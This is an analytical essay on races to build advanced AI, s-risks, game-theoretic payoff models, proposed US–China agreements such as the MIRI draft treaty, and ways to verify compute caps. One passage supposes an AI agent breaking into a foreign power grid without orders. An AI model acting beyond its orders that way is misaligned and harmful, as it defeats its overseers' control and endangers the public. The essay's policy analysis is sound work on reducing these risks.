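Care for AI systems that might suffer is especially easy to give up. Such care could include studying which training methods are likely to cause distress, or limiting the number of copies of a system until researchers understand it better. Both take time or computing power, and neither makes the product better for customers. Meat producers face a similar problem, since a farm that gives its animals more space has higher costs than its competitors. But people can see that a pig is in pain, while nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system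 is. Developers also have a reason to train systems not to complain about their treatment, because complaints make a product inconvenient. This training would remove a possible warning sign without necessarily removing any suffering.

If AI systems can suffer, competition might contribute to the incidental s-risks that Baumann described, even if no company is cruel. Each company would only have to expect its competitors to run as many copies of their AI systems as they can sell. This argument rests on general reasoning about costs and incentives. It lacks direct evidence, such as a comparison of how companies treat their systems under stronger and weaker competition.

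Tomasik argues in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that a hasty race is bad for humans but might be good for the unsafe AIs that result from it, since they would get to pursue their own goals. Someone who cares about those AIs for their own sake should therefore see the race as less of a loss. But this applies only to the AI that comes out on top, and gives little reason to expect a good outcome for any simulations or subordinate systems it might run.

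### Whether secrecy slows the race

If Tomasik is right that rivals withhold insights about capability as well as safety, hostility slows progress in one way while speeding it up in others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, stress that racing speeds up progress. If it doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them.

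If secrecy slowed safety and capabilities research by the same proportion, the technical risk would be unchanged, because safety researchers would know only as much when AI reached a given level as they would have without secrecy. Legislatures and treaty negotiators would still benefit, because they would have more time to act before AI reached that level. Secrecy would also reduce the technical risk if companies kept publishing safety results while guarding the methods that earn them money.

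However, insights that make AI more capable are hard to keep secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies cannot currently prevent a determined state from stealing their models. Competitors can also copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. Secrecy therefore probably slows rivals less than Tomasik hoped, and a race also draws in money and people, which speeds everyone up. His argument somewhat weakens the case against racing but seems unlikely to reverse it.

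### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the view they reject in some detail. It rests on four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
- A state's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Other states are racing already, or will.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in this race. That year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wanted democracies to use AI to gain military superiority. Fudenberg and Koh recount that by September 2026 he was calling for slower development of the most advanced AI.

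Supporters of racing add that delay would postpone the benefits of safe AGI, which could cure diseases and make people richer. They also argue that alignment researchers need advanced models to study and to use as assistants, so slowing the development of these models would slow alignment research too.

The fear of a worse regime deserves particular attention from people who want to prevent s-risks, because a dictator with a decisive advantage could make cruelty permanent, and no foreign power could intervene. If one competitor were much more likely than another to use its power this way, keeping it from winning might prevent more suffering than making the race a little safer.

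Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example of how a government might reason. Suppose the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, then on these figures it should go ahead. But the 20 per cent depends partly on what the United States does. Racing would give China more reason to build superintelligence, and an agreement might give it less. If American restraint brought the figure below 10 per cent, the same reasoning would favour holding back.

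They also doubt that an American victory would protect democracy. If superintelligence could overpower every foreign army, then the company, project leader or security officials who controlled it could overpower everyone else in the United States. Building it quickly and in secret would leave little time to prevent that. S-risks might then depend more on the motives of a few people than on the constitution they started under. This possibility makes winning less valuable, though countries with stronger checks on their leaders may still be less dangerous winners than others.

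Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether leading the race would give a state a decisive advantage. A small lead may not be enough. A state might need, for example, systems at level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15, and the rivals could prevent such a gap by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. A winner would also face dangers that alignment doesn't remove, such as misuse by its own leaders or a gradual transfer of power to AI systems.

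But doubts about a decisive advantage also make losing less frightening. If the runner-up can catch up later, a worse regime will not dominate the world by winning the race, so both sides have less at stake than they think.

### What each side assumes about the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument in four payoff tables, which begin with a prisoner's dilemma and end with a stag hunt. The first four rows below give their numbers, and the fifth gives Katzke and Futerman's. The last column shows how likely a state must think the other side is to hold back for holding back to be its own better choice.

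| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | never enough |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | never enough |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | never enough |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | more than 1 in 3 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | more than 1 in 9 |

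Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their numbers only to rank outcomes, so the last column is just an illustration, but the ranking is enough to show where the disagreement lies. In the third row, a state does at least as well by racing as by holding back, and it does better if the other side races. The dangers of a race and the doubts about a decisive advantage are therefore not enough to make restraint the better choice. The game becomes a stag hunt only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation limits the dangers and may also reduce the risk of war. Someone who thinks these benefits are small could accept the rest of the argument and still want to race.

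On the other hand, their numbers may make racing look better than it is, because they set aside the possibility that extinction is worse than domination by a rival. If the value of a mutual race in the fourth row fell from 1 to −1, a state would do better by holding back, whatever the other side did. They also take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race no matter what, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

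*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming instead that a state values its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone then falls behind, so every state cuts safety to the minimum. This result is unsurprising because the formula leaves out the harm from losing control of AI. The assumption may still describe some governments fairly well, because defeat by a rival can seem immediate while a loss of control seems remote.

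In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) explicitly include the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, measured against the value of a safe victory, which they set at 1. A catastrophe in their model can be worse than total defeat, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model is never worse than a rival's success when enmity is 1. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and that pausing removes this risk.

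In a simplified version, two equally capable states compete for a winner-take-all prize, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each still has an even chance of a safe victory later, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is how many times as bad the state considers a catastrophe as a safe victory is good. Racing alone is therefore worth more than mutual restraint unless *C* is above about 2.3.

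In the full model of Roussel and colleagues, both states pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they do not. Between these extremes, in some conditions each state pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. In others, the leader pauses while the weaker state races because it sees its only chance to overtake. States that are nearly equal are the most likely to race, which agrees with the 2013 result that a small lead leaves little room for safety.

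Roussel and colleagues think fear of a catastrophe is growing, citing open letters and opinion polls. But their model depends on what governments believe, and public concern is only indirect evidence of that. Because beliefs matter so much, talk of an unavoidable race could help cause one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers let anyone download their models.

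### How close was the race in late 2026?

Judging by their published models, the leading companies were close together. *Mozilla's The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a ranking from 1 September 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The top four models were all closed, meaning that their developers did not let others download them. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was three points behind the leader. The top four were therefore within three points of each other, and unless one company made all four, the leader had a very close competitor.

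The gap between the United States and China was larger, though estimates varied. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14, in data to about the end of 2025. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how far China trailed after that. Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind on average in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months in September.

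*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that, as of 3 December, China's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag was greater for some dangerous skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, China's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

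Commentators disagreed about whether the AI gap between the US and China was narrowing or widening. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper *China Daily*, reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could grow to as much as nine months. A small difference in scores can represent several months of work, so the two figures are closer than they look.

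China was much further behind in computing power, at least among smaller developers. *Epoch AI's Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI's advantage was even larger. These two companies do not represent all of China, and efficient methods can make up for part of the difference. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the computing power. But a company with less computing power can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. The gap could widen if AI systems take over more of the research, because computing power would then determine how many of these systems a company can run.

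None of these estimates directly measures how much a leader could slow down for safety without losing its lead. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that this depends on how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Part of China's progress comes from its own chips, data and researchers, but part comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If half of China's progress depended on American progress and stopped during an American pause, a four-month lead would last eight months, whereas if none of it did, the lead would last four. Tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it is probably important and relatively easy to reduce.

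The true gaps may also differ from those between published models, because companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. If the published gaps are roughly right, an American company probably has more to fear in the short run from other American companies than from Chinese ones. A lead of several months over China would leave time for some extra testing, but a company that took that time when its American competitors did not could be overtaken by one of them within weeks.

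## What could states agree to?

An agreement between governments on AI could be as modest as an emergency hotline or as ambitious as a single project in which rivals build advanced AI together. More ambitious agreements are harder to reach and not always better at preventing s-risks. Some would either slow a race or restrain hostile powers from threatening each other, but not both.

### Hotlines and advance notice

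The weakest agreements, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, make each side's behaviour easier to understand without limiting it. Several appear in an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The United States and China could begin with a hotline between senior officials. Later, each government could confidentially tell the other each year what its most important AI systems can do, what hardware they run on and where its data centres are. Each could also give notice before a large training run.

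A hotline would help most after an accident. If an AI agent broke into a foreign power grid without orders, its government would want to explain quickly that this was not an attack. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so the other side might not believe the explanation. Disclosures that the other side can check are worth more, because they could correct mistakes that lead a state to overestimate its chances in a war.

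Neither measure helps when power is about to shift. In the earlier example, B already knows the odds when it attacks, so if it got advance notice of A's training run, it would learn only how little time it had left.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains differing views on how much openness can achieve. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states misjudge one another, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because rivals cut corners. States could agree with Kreps about the danger and share more information without going faster.

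### Shared testing standards

A common testing standard would more directly affect the precautions developers take. The MIRI draft suggests that the United States and China develop one for AI models that could help people make biological and similar weapons. A developer in a race has reason to drop tests for very improbable disasters. If both governments required these tests, neither country's developers would fall behind the other's by running them.

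The benefit depends on which tests the governments choose. They are likely to begin with dangers that frighten both, such as biological weapons. A standard aimed at s-risks would also have to examine whether a system makes extreme threats when bargaining, or keeps punishing an opponent after the punishment stops being useful. Researchers could probably design such tests, starting from existing negotiation experiments. But nobody knows what a test for whether the system itself suffers should measure.

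Testing AI systems does little to prevent conflict between governments, because a system that passes every test and obeys its owners will also carry out their threats.

### Limits on particular uses

Governments can also agree not to use AI for certain purposes. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went further in November 2026, agreeing that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how this would work, and that Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time. The MIRI draft also suggests a pledge not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks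 on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections.

These limits reduce the risk that a machine starts or escalates a war by mistake. They do less to prevent deliberate threats, because a human who has to approve an attack can still threaten one. A use limit aimed at agential s-risks would have to forbid states from deliberately creating suffering or threatening to do so. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, is a partial precedent. A leader willing to threaten an atrocity might also be willing to break a treaty, so a ban on preparations would probably help more than a ban on threats. Without the hardware and software to carry out the threat, the leader would struggle to make it credible.

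These limits on use do little to prevent racing. Two governments can keep humans in charge of every missile and still spend all they can on overtaking each other. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a use limit would matter only if it reduced enmity. If signing one created enough goodwill to lower enmity from 1 to 0.9, a team with a lead of 0.3 would raise its safety level only from 0.30 to 0.33.

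### Why traditional arms control fits AI badly

There is broad agreement in the RAND and Perry World House collection that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give the most detailed explanation. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, so an inspector who visits a nuclear power plant learns little about the host country's tanks and aircraft. AI is different because the same model might plan deliveries for a shop and supplies for an army. To find out what it was doing, inspectors would have to see algorithms, data and plans that reveal military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control, because states that would benefit from mutual restraint still can't accept the inspections.

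They propose that states stop trying to limit AI itself and instead keep military AI recognisable. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an AI cartel, would require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on distinct hardware or leave a record of their decisions that humans can follow. Similar choices have made weapons easier to recognise before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets similarly. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could easily tell the two apart.

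Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States and China could manage this alone, because other countries and private companies also have considerable capabilities. Members of the cartel would therefore make compliance a condition for sharing military AI with their allies. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in a note that the proposal works only if cheating brings a small and brief advantage, and if the first state to reach AGI can't use it to eliminate its rivals. People who fear a race to superintelligence are usually most worried that the winner could do this, and the cartel would be least reliable in that case.

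In a less extreme world, recognisable weapons would help states judge one another's strength, which would remove one cause of war. But member states would still compete, and the rules would not cover civilian systems, where most digital minds would presumably exist.

### Caps on training

A cap on the computation used to train AI would apply whatever the system's purpose, so states would not have to tell military AI from civilian AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a similar limit in 1974, when they capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

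A cap on training computation weakens over time on its own. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the limit would achieve as much as one 243 times as large does today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

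While it lasts, a cap takes away much of the reason to race, since a developer that skips a safety test can't use the time saved to train a larger model. It also makes sudden shifts of power less likely. A cap that kept A's new system to a modest improvement would remove B's reason to attack.

A cap on training computation would do little about threats between powers that already have the means to make them. They would keep their nuclear arsenals and their existing AI models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than the MIRI draft would allow. A government could use these models to plan an attack or run an extortion campaign. A cap also wouldn't help two governments that had each committed to a different idea of a fair settlement.

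A training cap would also miss much of the incidental risk, because it limits how developers make new models but not how many copies of an existing model they run. If existing models could suffer, the number of copies could keep growing as fast as companies could buy chips.

### A draft agreement to halt

The MIRI draft combines a cap with controls on chips and research. It aims to stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could admit some of them as members. A technical body under the council would run the system day to day and could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but these changes would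 lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Report in advance with all code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the draft would allow, and training OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B took about five times as much. The technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

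The rules on chips are meant to make the limits enforceable. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared and monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, whereas a data centre with 100,000 would pass the upper limit in less than three hours. Governments would have 120 days to bring all clusters above the 16-chip threshold under monitoring, although an appendix allows up to two years for the smallest of them. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models, and factories could continue making new chips under supervision.

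The draft also restricts research, because better methods would weaken the cap. The restrictions cover work that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods that could escape monitoring, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which only to monitor. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

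The agreement would have no end date. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters. Scher and colleagues leave open the conditions for ending the halt. As possible conditions, they suggest a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. They think meeting these conditions could take decades.

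*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a halt with three other futures. In one, the US government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide. In another, governments continue to leave development mostly to private companies. In the third, states restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
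|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the judgement of two authors who favour a halt. The low rating for war is plausible for wars that a sudden lead in AI would provoke, but less plausible for a territorial dispute between nuclear powers, which a halt would not change. A lasting halt would also keep the worst agential s-risks from becoming possible, because threats on that scale need technology that does not exist yet. The powers would have more time before they faced such threats, but would not necessarily become better at handling them.

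The halt would also depend partly on threats. As a last resort, the draft allows states to sabotage or bomb AI facilities in any country that breaks the rules, including countries that never joined. A government that misjudged other states' resolve could end up in a war. Still, these threats are much less dangerous than the kind that could lead to s-risks, because they target hardware, carrying them out need not involve mass suffering, and the draft rules out annexation and regime change.

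The draft is about human survival. Its preamble warns of the deaths of all people, the word "suffering" appears only in a footnote about conventional weapons, and its articles make no provision for the welfare of AI systems. To prevent stockpiling, the council could limit how many AI chips factories make each year. That would also limit how many copies of a model anyone could run, which might unintentionally help AI systems. People who worry about s-risks could try to add conditions for ending the halt, such as better evidence about which systems can suffer and an agreement on threats. Governments could discuss such changes at the review conference that the draft schedules every three years.

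### Technology in return for restraint

A country that is behind in AI has an obvious reason to object to stopping, since it would stay behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain that might persuade it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't build bombs. In the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology.

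In the model, a leader and a laggard each decide in every period whether to do research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits and has some chance of being the last step to transformative AI, which gives the winner a lasting advantage and does the loser lasting harm. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently.

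Whether the states keep the deal depends on the size of the gap. In Stafford and Trager's main example, a discovery is worth 0.9 points per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. Each state that does research loses 1 point per period and also lowers both states' expected payoffs by 0.25 through the risk of accidents. The winner of the race gains 1 point in every later period, and the loser loses 4.

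| Leader's advantage, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the deal | Shares | The deal holds |
| 3 or more | Would accept | Prefers not to share | Race |

Both sides have reason to accept the deal only when the gap between them is moderate. If the gap is too small, the laggard has a good chance of winning and won't give it up in return for the leader's old discoveries. If the gap is too large, the leader has little to fear from a race, so it would rather keep its discoveries to itself than give up 0.45 points per period for each one it shares.

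This pattern does not always hold. If the ordinary benefits of AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any deal, and if they are very large, no gap makes a bargain possible. The bargain also fails at every gap when Stafford and Trager reduce the cost of losing from 4 points to 1, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything. No one knows how many months of real progress correspond to one discovery in the model, so the model can't be used to judge whether the present gap between the United States and China would allow a bargain. The growing commercial value of AI may have made the bargain harder to sustain.

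Paying a laggard to stop racing often works less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader paid, the gap would widen until the leader was so far ahead that it could safely stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing before then, so a leader that expected this response would never begin to pay. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. Karl Mueller similarly concludes, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. But he warns that shared technology can make a rival better at attacking.

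The bargain would preserve safety precautions fairly well. Only one side would do research, so there would be fewer accidents, and the laggard would receive methods the leader had already tested. It would protect less well against conflict, because the leader keeps the last discovery and the lasting advantage it brings. In the model, the laggard can respond only by racing, but a real state that saw this coming might attack. The model also includes only harms and benefits to the two states, so suffering among animals or digital minds would not affect the bargain unless one of the governments cared about it.

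### A joint project

States could make the last discovery together, which would avoid the question of who gets it. Scher and colleagues mention two earlier proposals of this kind: Brundage's "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and a Multinational AGI Consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis put forward in 2023.

In theory, a joint project would address both routes to suffering. If A and B receive the same system on the same day, neither expects the other to become much stronger, so neither has that reason to attack. They can also spend an extra year on tests without falling behind each other. This works only if nobody outside the project is close to catching up, so the project would need something like the MIRI draft's limits on everyone else.

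Scher and colleagues prefer to stop first, because no one, including an international team, yet knows how to align a superintelligence. A joint project would be no safer than a national one if its members insisted on a deadline. They would also have to agree in advance on what the system is for and who may give it orders. Each government would want terms that favoured its own side, so the dispute that might have led to war would continue inside the project. If the partners fell out halfway, each would leave with much of the knowledge it needed to race.

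The negotiation over the system's purpose could matter more for s-risks than any limit on computation. Tomasik feared that hostile governments would leave each other's interests out of the AI they built. In a shared project, they would have to include at least the interests of every member. Animals and digital minds would not be represented in the negotiation, but a member that cared about them could ask for a rule against creating minds that suffer or using the system for extortion. The others might agree if they had to give up little in return.

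## How could such an agreement be checked and enforced?

A government willing to hold back if its rival does needs a way to find out whether the rival is holding back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a state's declared AI work is what the state claims, and that the state isn't doing other work in secret. Declared work is easier to check because inspectors at least know where to look.

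### Following the chips

Most proposals start with chips because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre, and that nobody could currently build a secret factory for the best ones.

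Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million might stay missing. Many of these probably belong to small, harmless owners, but some could be at a hidden site.

Inspectors also need to know that chips stay where they are supposed to be. They could start counting chips on site immediately, but this takes a lot of labour. A less laborious method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response shows that the chip is near the server. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as new but highly effective, and think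 governments could introduce it within about a year. The method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

Inspection visits can fail too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included deceiving inspectors.

### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site a tenth of that size has cooling equipment like a hotel's or hospital's, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

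Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, which draw a lot of power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use a lot of power, and inspectors need the power company's cooperation to see the records. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might be able to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

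Outside observers can estimate computing capacity in China without inspectors. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest site. Such estimates are good enough to compare national capacities, but they don't show what the chips are used for.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips each customer used and for how long, and software can often recognise training from patterns of power and network use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a test in which such software was 95 per cent accurate across ten model designs. However, the operators in that test had no reason to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the method against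 operators who disguise it.

In a more demanding check, the developer keeps detailed records of a training run, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces of it to see whether they get the same result. If the declared work accounts for all the hours the chips could have run, no time is left for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would need reliable measurements of total use and a computing cluster that both governments trust with their secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call that cluster "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

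The measuring equipment was still experimental in late 2026. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) relies on electrical measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, whereas a data centre can have hundreds of thousands of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a device that would record the data going in and out of a cluster. A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip could give more precise evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it.

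Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least developed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful and concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The two views are compatible, because the second depends on a programme to build and install special equipment, and nobody has yet started one on the necessary scale. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to begin preparing verification measures.

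### Staff and inspectors

Employees can report violations without any new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, and interviews with staff are also relatively simple. Nobody knows how well either would work, because this depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable AI, so others might notice if a government recruited them into a secret programme. This advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

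An agreement also needs inspectors. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found three arrangements in past treaties. Most often the parties inspect one another, but some treaties create a new organisation and others use an existing one. The researchers favour a combination for AI, which seems sensible because rivals have the strongest motive both to find cheating and to spy.

### A cap in chips, days and megawatts

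Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs that use more than a fixed number of operations. The MIRI draft sets the limit at 10²⁴, another proposal at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations.

An H100 running at about half its peak speed performs roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take one chip 10¹¹ seconds, or about 1.16 million days. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 11,600 chips. They draw about 12 MW, assuming one kilowatt for each chip and its share of the server. The chips and power needed for the other limits scale in proportion.

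| Cap in operations | H100s for a 100-day run | Power | Time at the largest known site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 116 | 0.12 MW | 11 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | 1,160 | 1.2 MW | 2 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 11,600 | 12 MW | 19 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 116,000 | 116 MW | 8 days |

The last column is for SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It assumes that the whole site works on a single run as efficiently as the smaller clusters do, though in practice coordinating so many chips would waste some of their time.

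Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. Only Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, at about 1,037 MW, can draw more power. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so their order could be wrong. Colossus 2 needs about 0.63 kilowatts to do the work of one H100, because newer chips are more efficient. The 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 7 MW on its hardware.

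Satellites would therefore probably find a site big enough to exceed the cap of 10²⁷ operations within 100 days. A site that could do 10²⁶ operations in that time would be close to the limit of what satellites can recognise, and one that could do 10²⁵ would look like many other commercial buildings. The cap applies to total operations, so a slower run can use a smaller site. Spread over a year, 10²⁶ operations would take about 3,200 H100s.

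Large sites are easy to find but hard to supervise closely enough. In the 90 days between quarterly inspections, Colossus 2 could perform more than 10²⁸ operations, over ten times the highest cap in the table. Cameras or meters would have to monitor it continuously and very accurately. If inspectors could not account for 1 per cent of its capacity, the equivalent of 15,000 H100s, that share could pass 10²⁶ operations in 77 days. Power readings alone are too imprecise for this, since AI data centres typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity, according to Epoch AI. The problem is also growing, as the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

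### How better methods weaken a cap

The threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assumed in the MIRI draft may be too slow. Epoch AI's evidence review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess that the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly factor of 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025.

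The next table applies these rates to a task that takes 10²⁶ operations today. The last column gives the time until 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, could finish the task in 100 days.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed in two years | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 years |
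| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 2.9 years |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10²² | 1.7 years |

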